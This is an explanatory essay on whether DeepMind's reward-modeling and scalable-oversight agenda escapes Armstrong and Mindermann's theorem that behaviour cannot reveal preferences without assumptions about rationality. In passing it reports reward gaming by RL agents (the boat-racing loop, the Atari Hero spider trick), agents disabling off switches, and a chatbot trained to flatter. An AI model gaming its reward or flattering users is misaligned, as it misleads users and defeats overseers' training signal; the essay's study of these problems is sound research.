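# DeepMind's reward-modeling agenda and the problem of inferring preferences from irrational agents

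## Why behaviour alone does not reveal preferences

Preference inference is the problem of working out what a person wants from what they do. Economists have studied it for decades, and since about 2000 artificial intelligence researchers have too, because a machine that acts on someone's behalf needs some description of that person's wishes. But people misjudge how long things take, forget things, and give in to temptation, so an observer has to decide which parts of their behaviour reflect what they want and which are mistakes.

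Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a person's behaviour cannot reveal their preferences without assumptions about how rational they are. In 2018, Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind proposed training AI agents on a reward learned from a user's feedback, with no explicit model of the user's rationality. One can read this proposal as a pragmatic answer to that result, although Leike and colleagues did not claim to get around it.

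Both works use the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, a way of training software agents by trial and error. A reward function gives each outcome or action a number that measures how good it is. A policy is a rule for what an agent does in each situation, and training looks for a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. The reward function for chess is easy to write down. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives it as 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Nobody can write down a reward function for scrambling an egg, so inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, infers the reward function from observed behaviour.

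Inferring preferences from behaviour requires an assumption about how preferences lead to actions. Some inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods assume that people act optimally. Others assume that people are Boltzmann-rational, meaning that they choose better options more often but make random errors, which become rarer as the difference in reward grows. IRL can work on a large scale under such assumptions. Rawat and Rust describe a model with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips, that improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.

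Human error is often systematic, though. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. Most readers recognise this as the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long tasks take. An observer who allows only for random error cannot tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish later.

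### The theorem

Armstrong and Mindermann asked what an observer can infer about a person's preferences without assuming anything about their rationality. They model the person with a reward function R, which gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1, and a planner p, which maps reward functions to policies. R represents what the person wants, and p determines how they act on it, so p contains all their rationality and bias. The person's policy is π = p(R), and the observer sees π and wants to know R.

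By assumption, the observer knows the person's policy π, which specifies what the person would do in every situation, and knows how the environment works, so watching for longer adds nothing. A planner p and a reward function R are *compatible* with the policy if p(R) = π, and the observer has to pick the right pair from among the compatible ones.

For any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π (Theorem 1). One such planner returns π whatever reward function it receives, which proves the theorem.

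Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial. It follows that every reward function fits the behaviour equally well, a condition known as unidentifiability. They call this a no-free-lunch result, after older theorems on the limits of optimisation without assumptions, and connect it with David Hume's argument that no "ought" follows from an "is" alone. Probability theory does not solve this problem. To calculate how likely a policy is given a reward function, an observer must average over planners, which requires a prior belief about which planners are likely, and the behaviour does not supply that prior.

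An assistant wants to help a woman who eats cake every evening when there is cake on the table. At least four different pairs, each made up of a set of preferences and a way of acting on them, would explain her behaviour.

| Planner | Reward function | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the highest reward | Eating 1, refusing 0 | Bring more cake |
| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest reward | Eating −1, refusing 0 | Take the cake away |
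| Indifferent: eats cake whatever the rewards are | 0 for everything | Nothing in particular |
| Weak-willed: takes the best action unless cake is within reach, then eats it | Eating −0.5, refusing 0.5, for the sake of her health | Keep cake out of the house |

The four pairs predict the same evenings. Most people would throw out the second and third at once and argue about the other two, but they would be drawing on what they already believe about cake and willpower. Suppose she remarks the next morning that she wishes she had refused. The remark is one more piece of behaviour, and the rational planner can accommodate it if she enjoys both cake and complaining. (Whether feedback that someone gives on request deserves different treatment is a separate matter.)

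Armstrong and Mindermann give a poker example in which two opposite motives lead to the same action. Alice holds a very strong hand against Bob, who has been betting with great confidence, and she calls. She may want his money and trust the odds. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win big, and have taken his confidence as a sign that he holds the one hand that beats hers. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that examining the calculation inside Alice's head might distinguish the two motives, but only for someone who already knew which parts of it represented the cards and which represented Bob's manner.

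An assistant who guesses wrong can do a lot of harm, and there is a bound on how well any assistant can guard against it. The measure is regret, the reward that the best possible policy would have earned minus the reward that the chosen policy earned. Write Reg(a, R) for the regret of an assistant's policy a when the true reward function is R. Then for every policy a,

max over R of Reg(a, R) ≥ ½ × (max over a′ and R of Reg(a′, R)).

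Whatever policy the assistant follows, its regret, meaning the reward it loses by not following the best policy, is at least half the worst possible regret under some reward function that remains possible. Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies agents whose reward signal may be wrong in arbitrary ways. The proof takes rewards between 0 and 1 and pairs every candidate reward function R with 1 − R, which fits the same observations under a different corruption. Over t steps, the rewards a policy earns under the two functions add up to t, so any gain under one is an equal loss under the other. The policy's regret in the worse case is at least the average of its regret in both. In the environment with the largest gap between the best and worst possible outcomes, that average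 is half the gap.

In the cake case, an assistant who always brings cake loses everything if the person wants to avoid cake. One who tosses a coin loses half on average either way, and no policy can guarantee a smaller loss. This bound assumes that any reward function and any corruption are possible, so Everitt and colleagues treat it as a reason to specify how observed reward relates to true reward.

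### Why more environments do not help

IRL researchers already knew that a reward function is hard to determine, and they had remedies for the older ambiguities. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) set aside ambiguities that are only a matter of units. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same choices as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. A more serious ambiguity arises when a single environment never offers a choice that would reveal the preference. Someone who crosses a river by the only bridge doesn't show which bridge they would prefer. Observing the agent in several environments helps, and Amin and Singh proved that an observer who can choose them freely needs only a small number to recover the reward function as fully as is theoretically possible. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*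 (2021) similarly shows that, for agents with a known form of noisy rationality, two suitably different environments are typically enough to determine the reward function up to an added constant.

These results all assume that the planner is known. If it isn't, observing the person in new environments doesn't help, because π already covers what the person does in every situation and Theorem 1 applies to all of π. Shah and colleagues add the assumption that people plan in much the same way across environments, which excludes planners that change arbitrarily from one environment to the next. They point out that an ambiguity remains. If a person is perfectly rational with reward function r, the hypothesis that the person is *minimising* −r predicts every action in every environment just as well. A machine that accepted this hypothesis and maximised −r would be working towards the outcome the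 person least wants.

### Why simplicity does not help

When many hypotheses fit the same data, scientists prefer the simple ones, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this principle does not rule out the anti-rational cake eater, even though she looks contrived. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object, and they build three absurd pairs that are nearly as simple as any compatible pair can be.

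One pair combines an indifferent planner, which returns π whatever the reward function, with a reward of zero for everything. Another combines a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the person actually does and 0 to anything else, so even habits and mistakes count as goals. The last pair reverses both signs, so the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward and the person's actual behaviour scores −1.

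The three absurd pairs are simple because each can be built from the shortest program for any compatible pair by adding a few symbols. Some of these symbols apply the compatible pair's planner to its reward function, which yields π, and the rest turn π into the absurd pair. Each absurd pair is therefore at most a small constant longer than the simplest compatible pair, whatever that simplest pair is.

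A similar argument applies to the sensible pair (p, R) and its opposite, (−p, −R). The planner −p, defined by −p(R) = p(−R), treats every reward as a penalty. Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, so (−p, −R) fits the behaviour whenever (p, R) does. The two descriptions differ only by a couple of minus signs, so simplicity gives almost no grounds for concluding that a person wants R rather than −R.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not rule out the indifferent planner, which runs about as fast as the policy itself. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function fails because each absurd pair already has one trivial half. Requiring the two halves to be about equally complex still allows hybrids that use one absurd pair in some situations and another in the rest.

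The algebra is proved, and so is the claim about complexity if the programming language is "reasonable", meaning that the operations just described take few symbols in it. The theorem fails in some languages. Armstrong and Mindermann mention one that encodes the true pair as the single symbol "0" and gives every other pair a very long description. They think ordinary languages are reasonable in this sense, and that seems right, but what makes a language reasonable in general is an open problem.

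The other half of their case is explicitly a conjecture that the true pair, the one that matches human judgements about which actions are mistakes and which reflect preferences, is considerably more complex than the simplest compatible pairs. The support is qualitative. A true pair has to specify the size of every bias in every situation and account for why an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a social security number, shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgements of rationality vary between cultures, between people, and in one person from day to day, which suggests that the pair contains choices that the policy does not determine. Philosophers and economists have also looked for a simple rule for inferring values from behaviour for a very long time without finding one.

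These arguments do not quite establish that the true pair is more complex than the policy. The true pair is complex, but the policy is the product of a human brain and must be very complex too. The shortest program for a person's behaviour may compute it from that person's real wants and biases, in which case the true pair would be among the simplest. The argument from undetermined choices is stronger, because it concerns information beyond what is in π, but it still relies on what people have failed to find. Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity would help less than one might hope, because the absurd pairs and the reversed pair would be only a few symbols longer than the true one, and a different choice of language could reverse the order.

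The result may not fully apply in practice, because engineers cannot compute Kolmogorov complexity and instead use regularisation, which penalises complicated models during training. In a note to a repost of Armstrong's essay on the result, Rohin Shah cautions that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and does not clearly extend to every regularisation technique. He reasonably treats the proof as suggestive evidence that regularisation would also fall short.

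### Normative assumptions

A reader of Armstrong's essay objected that common sense quickly rules out the absurd cases. The reader had used a knife that morning to make a sandwich, not to stab themselves, and the reversed reward function gets this wrong. Armstrong agreed that any particular reward function is easy to rule out. But he argued that many others simpler than the right one would remain, and that an observer who kept adding examples until only the right one was left would have written it by hand. The reader still thought a few obvious constraints might be enough, and Armstrong wanted to see them written out first. Both accept that the constraints have to come from outside the behaviour, since calling the sandwich the sane choice is already a judgement about what people want.

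Armstrong and Mindermann call such judgements normative assumptions. These are assumptions about what a person values, or about what counts as that person's mistake, and observation cannot supply them. Every working method of reward inference contains some. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) states that a method must either assume how rewards turn into behaviour or learn it from data. The paper's method learns it from examples of behaviour whose rewards are already known, so someone has to supply those rewards first.

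People regularly judge what others want and which of their actions are mistakes, and they often agree, although the theorem applies to them as much as to machines. *Normative assumptions regret* observes that almost everyone regards it as a bias rather than a value when an irrelevant number changes what a buyer will pay. *Three anchorings number attitude and taste* compares that case with two others about the price of chocolate. Paying more because the chocolate tastes better is plainly a preference, but people would disagree about whether paying less because the seller is rude is a preference or a bias.

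Since observation alone cannot produce this agreement, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions beyond favouring simple explanations. They see "no reason for despair" in the theorem. They propose finding a small set of simple normative assumptions of the kind people already make about one another, building those in, and inferring the rest from data.

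## DeepMind's proposal: learn the reward from feedback

Armstrong and Mindermann wanted to build some assumptions about people into the machine and infer the rest from behaviour. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues proposed having people judge what the machine does. They started from the engineering problem that tasks such as answering email or running a business have no score, and the only standard of success is what the user intends. They call the task of building agents that act on those intentions the "agent alignment problem".

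In one boat-racing game, an agent learned to circle in a lagoon, collecting points from buoys that kept reappearing, and never finished the race. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, changed the course of a game against the champion Lee Sedol with Move 37, which no human would have recommended. An agent that merely copied people would not have circled in the lagoon, but it would not have found Move 37 either. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019), Leike explained that only the goal distinguishes the two cases, so people need a way to tell agents what the goal is.

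### The training loop

Reward modeling grew out of joint experiments with OpenAI, which DeepMind (2017) presented as a step towards systems that non-experts can teach. The agent acts in its environment, and the user judges some of the results, for instance by choosing the better of two clips of its behaviour. A reward model, usually a neural network, learns from these judgments to predict how the user would judge other outcomes. Its predictions serve as the agent's reward, and the agent adjusts its policy to collect more of that reward, which produces new behaviour for the user to judge.

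All of this happens at the same time, because agents find loopholes in a reward model that has stopped learning. In the Atari game Hero, one agent repeatedly collected reward by starting to fire at a spider and then turning away so that the shot missed. A user who is still watching can give this behavior negative feedback, and the reward model learns the correction.

The reward model represents what the user wants, and the policy represents how to get it. Because they are separate, the user doesn't have to respond to every action or work out which earlier moves led to a good result. The agent's training does that. A person can tell from a video whether an agent has done a backflip without being able to do one. Researchers can also test the reward model separately to see whether the agent failed because it had the wrong goal or because it pursued the right one badly.

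### Assumptions and aims

Leike and colleagues assume that a machine can learn a user's intentions accurately enough for their agenda to work. They argue that most people learn what others want, and that neural networks with enough labelled examples have learned other concepts that are hard to define, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs. The comparison with cats is weaker than it looks, because people rarely mislabel the animal in a photograph but can be wrong about what they want. And if people understand one another well because they share normative assumptions, a machine would need some way to learn those assumptions.

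The agenda also assumes that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it. Computer scientists widely believe something similar about a large class of mathematical problems. Finding a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once can take exponentially long with known algorithms, but checking a proposed trip is quick. Yes-or-no questions are an exception, since judging the answer can be as hard as giving it. Leike and colleagues think judging becomes easier again if the answer comes with an explanation.

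Leike (2022), in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, gave academic reviewing as further evidence that evaluating work is easier than producing it. A paper for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, takes over 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, but review committees agree on 77 percent of decisions to accept or reject. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because committees that reject most papers will often agree by chance, and committees with the same prejudices will agree on the wrong papers. Leike also gave counterexamples, such as that it is easier to write your signature than to check whether a squiggle is your signature.

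Leike and colleagues call their aim pragmatic. They seek a "minimal viable product" that aligns agents in practice, much as physicists understand physics well enough to reach the moon without having unified gravity with the other forces. The method should keep working for agents with superhuman abilities, and it should cost no more than training unaligned agents. They consider a single agent with a single user, setting aside whose preferences an agent should serve and how to combine the preferences of many people. They stress that success is not guaranteed.

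Within those limits, Leike and colleagues hope that one correct reward function would remove a whole class of problems, including agents that disable their off switches or cause needless damage. They offer a short proof that such a function exists. Let H be the set of histories, meaning sequences of actions and observations, in which the agent behaves as it should. If H is not empty, let r be a function that rewards the agent every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to H. Any optimal policy under r then produces histories in H. Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether anyone can identify a good reward function, and never disputed that one exists. Leike and colleagues likewise treat learning r from a reasonable amount of data as an unsolved practical problem.

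### Recursive reward modeling

Some outcomes, such as a page of machine code or the effects of a new gene on an ecosystem, are too technical, too large or too slow for a person to judge. Recursive reward modeling uses agents to help the user judge other agents. The user trains an agent A₁ by ordinary reward modeling on a task they can judge unaided. A₁ then helps the user judge A₂ on a harder task, and in general Aₖ₋₁ helps the user judge Aₖ.

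Leike and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that writes fantasy novels. Judging one draft properly means reading the whole book, and training would require judgments of many drafts. So the user first trains an assistant to summarise the plot, check the spelling and grammar, describe how the characters develop, and assess the flow of the prose. Most educated people could do these tasks, so the user can tell whether the assistant does them well. The user then uses the assistant's reports to judge the novel, and the writing agent's reward model learns from that judgment.

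In the 2019 interview, Leike extended the scheme to designing a computer chip too complicated for any expert to understand. The user lists what matters about the chip, such as its speed and how it handles heat, and assigns a helper agent to evaluate each item. If a helper's report is too hard to judge, the user divides that job further, until a person can judge each of the smallest jobs directly. Training starts with these smallest jobs and works upwards. A single model then learns to predict the verdict of the whole tree of people and helpers, and its predictions become the reward for the agent that designs the chip.

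The user's list has to be complete, because the new agent may sacrifice anything the list leaves out. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could propose the list and another could look for omissions.

DeepMind's proposal leaves open whether errors accumulate from level to level. Suppose each level preserved 95 percent of the correct judgments from the level below, and no errors were corrected. After five levels, a depth that Leike thought might cover many tasks, only 77 percent would still be correct. But errors might also shrink if several agents checked the same work or some agents were trained specifically to find mistakes. If the errors stay within bounds, one can argue by induction that every agent in the chain is aligned.

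In 2019 Leike said that the recursive part was still an idea. Testing it well required a task too hard for people to judge directly but easy enough for the agents of the time, and few tasks met both conditions. He also doubted that the method suited moral philosophy, where he didn't know how to judge whether a change in someone's values was an improvement. This matters for the theorem because normative assumptions raise the same difficulty.

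### What Leike and colleagues say about the theorem

Leike and colleagues cite Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem once, in a survey of alternatives to their approach. They describe IRL as a form of reward modeling in which the feedback is observed behaviour, and they make two criticisms of it.

DeepMind makes two criticisms of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). The first is the familiar point that behaviour alone does not determine the reward function. DeepMind notes that assumptions about the person's rationality can solve this problem, but accepts that IRL is impossible "in full generality", citing the theorem. The second is that acting on a preference can be an inefficient way to communicate it. Someone who wants coffee at eight every morning can say so much more easily than they can make it at eight for several days while a machine watches.

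They do not discuss the theorem further. If IRL is a form of reward modeling, the theorem applies to at least that form, and they do not say whether it applies to the others.

They also discuss cooperative IRL, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016 to deal with the inefficiency. Cooperative IRL is a game for two players, a user and an agent, who start with the same prior belief about the user's reward function. The user then learns what the function is, and both players act to maximise it, so the user has a reason to behave informatively. Leike and colleagues object that the agent's performance depends on the prior, so designers have replaced the problem of specifying a reward function with that of specifying a prior over reward functions. They also consider the optimal solution unrealistic, because nobody can dictate exactly how the user behaves and real users are not fully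 aware of their preferences. A user who could observe their own reward function would just give it to the agent.

DeepMind's objection to the prior also applies to some extent to reward modeling. Its researchers acknowledge that a reward model may need a lot of data and the right inductive bias, a built-in tendency to generalise in some ways rather than others.

### Why one might read the agenda as an answer

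Leike and colleagues did not write the agenda as a reply to the theorem, but it changes the theorem's problem in ways that make it easier. The theorem's observer can only watch what people do, while a system that uses reward modeling can ask them what they prefer. An assistant could describe two evenings to the woman who eats cake, one with cake in the house and one without, and ask which she would prefer. If she is weak-willed, she might give a considered answer and still eat the cake when it is in front of her. Her answer is also behaviour, so asking helps only if her answers are less distorted than her actions.

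Leike and colleagues also limit what the agent has to learn to the user's intentions for "the task at hand". An agent that books flights has to know what its user thinks about prices and long layovers, but it can ignore their views on friendship. This narrower goal requires fewer assumptions, but it still requires some, because a traveller who always picks the cheapest ticket and always regrets it presents the same puzzle as the woman with the cake.

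Reward modeling also requires the user only to judge well, not to act well. The graduate student who misses deadlines can still say that a paper finished a week early is better than one finished late. Since the agent does the planning, the data includes the student's errors of judgment but not their planning errors.

Finally, the agenda has a lower standard of success than identifying the true reward function. Leike and colleagues want to say with confidence that new systems are "more aligned than the current systems", which could be true even if the learned reward function were wrong in places. But someone still has to compare the two systems, and if they rely on the same kind of judgment that trained the reward model, they will miss any mistake that both sets of judgments share.

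### What the agenda leaves unsolved

Leike and colleagues say that reward gaming, in which the agent exploits errors in the reward model, is possibly the greatest weakness of their approach. They give less prominence to a problem more closely related to the theorem, which is that people are generally bad at training agents with numerical rewards. The rewards people give often depend on what the agent is currently doing, so the same outcome can earn different rewards at different times. In the longer term, Leike and colleagues want algorithms that learn how people give feedback, but they point out that this creates a bootstrapping problem, because an algorithm would have to learn to interpret feedback before it could interpret any.

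DeepMind proposes starting with established kinds of feedback, such as comparisons and demonstrations, then using these to teach the algorithm richer kinds. This is a sensible way to build a system, but it doesn't explain the first step. Someone has to decide what a comparison reveals about the user's wishes before the algorithm can learn anything from one.

They also claim that a large enough model would learn the correct reward function from unlimited data "from the right distribution". In the extreme case, the model could be a table that lists a reward for every situation. "The right distribution" refers to which situations the data cover, but a user may misjudge one of those situations every time. A table built from that user's feedback would reproduce the mistake no matter how much data went into it. The claim holds only if the user's errors cancel out, which is an assumption about the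 user's rationality.

### What became of the programme

Leike moved to OpenAI in early 2021 and later to Anthropic, and his goal became narrower. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, he described the minimal viable product as an AI system that can do alignment research faster than people can. He conceded that recursive reward modeling "won't scale indefinitely", but argued that it only had to scale far enough for people to supervise that research.

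Language models had made him more hopeful. A few years earlier, researchers had expected to train agents from scratch, and those agents would have had little knowledge of people. Language models already contain detailed knowledge of human preferences, learned from text. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human feedback, needed only about 50,000 comparisons, and the training raised its human preference scores as much as making the model over 100 times larger. Leike and colleagues had guessed in 2018 that agents with concepts such as fairness and cooperation might be easier to align. Text may also be a source of normative assumptions, since people often write about what they want and what they regret.

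In the 2022 essay, Leike also answered the objection that a model may know things it cannot explain. For example, it might design a drug by predicting the drug's effects on the body, but be unable to show anyone why the drug is safe. Leike said people would have to reject work they could not check, even if it was correct, and might have to do some tasks themselves. He thought this might be expensive but expected the hardest obstacles to be elsewhere.

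In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike told Filan that unaided human feedback "just won't scale" to much more capable systems, because it relies on people understanding in detail what the system is doing. He saw its natural continuation as scalable oversight, a family of methods, including recursive reward modeling and debate, that use AI to help people evaluate difficult work. These methods still rely on the assumption that judging is easier than doing, which Leike (2024) described as a common theme in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

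Google DeepMind, as the company is now called, pursues a similar idea under the name amplified oversight. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which Shane Legg and Tom Everitt from the 2018 paper co-wrote, sets the demanding target of a training signal as good as one from a human overseer who understood all the system's reasons for its output and could reflect without limit on the right decision. One way to approach this target is to have two copies of a model show a human judge the flaws in each other's answers. In 2018 DeepMind cited Move 37 as an example of the creativity that reward modeling should permit. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) uses it to show how hard oversight can be, since even Go experts did not see at first how good the move was.

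The 2025 plan also acknowledges that people may be systematically biased even on fairly simple questions. If this is a problem in practice, the plan suggests modelling the biases and correcting for them. That would bring back an explicit model of human error, which the 2018 agenda did not use.

AI systems now do part of the judging. In his January 2026 essay *Alignment is not solved*, Leike said Anthropic had reduced harmful behaviour in its models partly by using synthetic data for reward modeling. One model probed another for misconduct, a third judged the result, and Anthropic's model Claude did most of the transcript reading. People still read and understood the models' outputs, which Leike considered important for making training data and measuring progress. He also reported that Anthropic had spent much of 2025 trying to improve oversight of hard tasks, the kind recursive reward modeling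 was meant for, but had no clear measure of success and made little progress.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, still called human feedback critical for aligning AI with human values. In October 2026, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* said that standard methods of training on human preferences depend on people judging outputs accurately, and warned that feedback may become unreliable once models begin to surpass the people giving it.

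## Does feedback avoid the theorem or hide the assumption?

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem already covers the answers people give in reward modeling, because the policy π describes what a person does in every situation, including when asked which of two videos is better.

The theorem can also be restated for feedback alone. The rater is the person whose feedback trains the reward model, and a rater model m is an assumption about how the rater's reward function turns into answers. Let q be the answers the rater would give to every possible question. For any reward function R, there is a rater model with m(R) = q, namely the one that returns q whatever R is. Neither Armstrong and Mindermann nor Leike and colleagues wrote out this version, but it follows in one line from Theorem 1. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) reach the same conclusion in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They treat a stated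 preference as one more human action, and cite the theorem to support the claim that nobody can learn both how people choose and what they value without further assumptions.

If the woman who eats cake tells her assistant that she would rather not have any in the house, she may mean it, or she may want the assistant to think well of her. If the assistant asks whether she was sincere, her answer will have the same possible explanations.

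### The rater model in the formula

Reward modeling had a rater model before the 2018 agenda. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. They showed contractors pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and the contractors took three to five seconds to say which was better. To turn these choices into rewards, the researchers assumed that a rater picks clip A over clip B with probability

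P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B)))).

Here r(A) is the total reward in clip A, and β measures how closely the rater's choices follow the reward. Christiano and colleagues leave β out, which is equivalent to setting it to 1. The rater chooses at random when β = 0 and almost always picks the clip with more reward when β is high. This is Boltzmann-rationality with two options. Chess ratings work similarly, in that the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

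Christiano and colleagues stated their assumptions about the rater. They included a 10 percent chance that the rater answers at random, because people make some mistakes even when the difference is obvious. They also noted that adding up the rewards in a clip treats the rater as indifferent to when things happen in it. The 2018 agenda does not repeat the formula, which may be why reward modeling can seem to assume nothing about the rater.

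A small example shows how much depends on this assumption. Suppose a chatbot gives two answers about a user's business plan. Answer A calls the plan brilliant, and answer B points out that the money runs out in March. A rater who sees this pair many times picks A 80 percent of the time. The formula then gives β(r(A) − r(B)) = ln 4, or about 1.39, but what that number means depends on the rater.

| Rater model | What the 80 percent implies |
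|---|---|
| Tends to pick the better answer (β = 1) | A is better by 1.39 |
| The same, but flattery adds 2 to A's appeal | B is better by 0.61 |
| Tends to pick the worse answer (β = −1) | B is better by 1.39 |
| Ignores the content and favours whichever answer comes first | Nothing about A or B |

The data are the same in every row. Shuffling the order of the answers would identify the last rater, but it wouldn't distinguish between the other three. If the real rater is the flattered one and the company trains as if the first row were true, it will get a chatbot that praises bad business plans.

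Better comparisons can measure how much a rater likes flattery, but they can't settle whether that liking should count. Engineers could collect pairs of answers that are equally accurate but differ in flattery, and find that flattery is worth 2 points to a rater. They would still have to decide whether to subtract those points as a bias or count them as a pleasure, since some people do want compliments. The same question arises when chocolate buyers pay less to a rude seller.

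Other errors in the rater model matter less. With a 10 percent chance of random answers, the gap in the first row becomes 1.61 instead of 1.39. Doubling β halves every gap but does not change which choice is best. The errors become serious when β changes from one question to the next. Say a rater picks A over B 80 percent of the time while fresh (β = 2), and C over D 80 percent of the time while tired (β = 0.5). The true gaps are 0.69 and 2.77, but a reward model that assumes β = 1 throughout learns 1.39 for both. An agent that had to choose between these two improvements would treat them as equal, although the second is worth four times as much as the first.

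### The same assumption in other kinds of feedback

One might hope that some other kind of feedback needs no rater model. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, make this look unlikely, although they were trying to help robots learn from more kinds of feedback and not to defend the theorem. Their method has two steps. The designer first works out which options the person was choosing from, then translates each option into something the robot could do. If C is the set of options and ψ(c) is the robot behaviour that option c stands for, the probability of choosing c is

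P(c) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′))),

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. With two options this is the comparison formula again. When a person demonstrates a task, the options are all the ways they could have done it. When someone pushes a robot's arm off course, the options are all the pushes they could have given, and ψ turns each push into a smoothly altered path. Someone who switches the robot off has chosen between letting it carry on and having it stand still from then on. Jeon and colleagues extend the idea to a pair of shoes lined up at the front door, since somebody must have preferred them that way.

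Leike and colleagues described IRL as a form of reward modeling in which the feedback is behaviour. Jeon and colleagues in effect do the reverse, treating feedback as behaviour, so it is hard to see how the theorem could apply to one and not the other. Their method also exposes assumptions that are easy to overlook when the feedback is a simple comparison. The designer has to guess what options the person was choosing from, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead to a wrong reward. For example, if someone switches the robot off because they are going to lunch, a robot that considers only its own conduct will conclude that it was about to do something terrible.

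Jeon and colleagues also derive the formula from the assumption that a person's choices come, on average, within a fixed distance of the best available reward. Among all the patterns of choice that fit this assumption, the Boltzmann-rational one assumes the least beyond it. This is a good reason to prefer the formula to other models of noisy choice, but only for someone who already believes that people choose fairly well. The derivation does not cover the rater who prefers the worse answer. *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (2022) makes the general point about demonstrations, ratings and comparisons: "All of these methods require a model of how humans give feedback."

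### What a rater model buys

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what can be learned from comparisons if raters follow the rater model's formula exactly and give unlimited answers. As Lang and colleagues state the result, the answers then determine the total reward of every possible sequence of events, up to one added constant that doesn't affect any choice.

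The proof relies on each probability corresponding to exactly one gap in reward. If a rater picks A over B 80 percent of the time, A's reward is 1.39 higher than B's. If the same rater picks B over C 73 percent of the time, B's reward is 1 higher than C's. So A's reward must be 2.39 higher than C's, and the rater should pick A over C about 92 percent of the time.

That last figure is a prediction, so if the rater picks A over C only 60 percent of the time, the formula does not describe this rater. Answers can therefore refute some rater models, which the bare theorem might not lead one to expect. But they can't refute the most worrying ones, in which the rater is consistently wrong, because the test detects only inconsistency. A rater with β = −1 would also produce 80, 73 and 92 percent, and so would a rater for whom flattery adds a fixed amount to each answer's appeal.

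Skalse and colleagues warn that their result depends very heavily on the exact form of the rater's errors. Oddly, it implies that a rater who makes mistakes is more informative than one who never does. Under the formula, mistakes become rarer as the gap between two options grows, so their frequency reveals the size of the gap, while a perfect rater's choices reveal only the order. If someone always ranks A above B and B above C, we still can't tell whether they would take B for certain over a coin toss between A and C, and an agent acting under uncertainty needs that information. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) presents an impossibility result about this kind of data in language models. Training on rankings alone can fail to improve a model, or make it significantly worse, even when the developers collect better data.

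So the full guarantee requires human error to follow a precise mathematical form, and researchers do not believe that it does. Lang and colleagues call Boltzmann-rationality false in practice, but they use it because they think it is optimistic, so any problem they find under it should be at least as bad with real people. That is a reasonable defence of the assumption when researchers are looking for problems, but it does not justify a developer's relying on the guarantee.

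Reward modeling can work without the full guarantee, though. In the 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues could check their results against the real scores of the games and robot tasks. Training on human feedback solved most of the tasks, and in a few it did better than training on the score itself. The contractors who gave the feedback had instructions about what counted as good and little reason to prefer anything else. The experiments are good evidence that the formula is close enough under those conditions, but only weak evidence about cases involving business plans or flattery.

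In practice, reward modeling needs a looser assumption, such as "people's answers mostly report what they want". This is a simple normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann called for. It excludes the rater who prefers the worse answer and the rater who ignores the content. On this reading, the DeepMind researchers picked an assumption and started building reward models on it, which neither escapes the theorem nor conflicts with it.

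Armstrong and Mindermann considered a similar assumption, noisy rationality, and rejected it as too strong because it leaves no room for systematic error. But they were writing about actions, and answers may be less distorted, as they would be if the woman with the cake is merely weak-willed. How much less depends on the question, and the flattered rater's answers may be no less distorted than actions.

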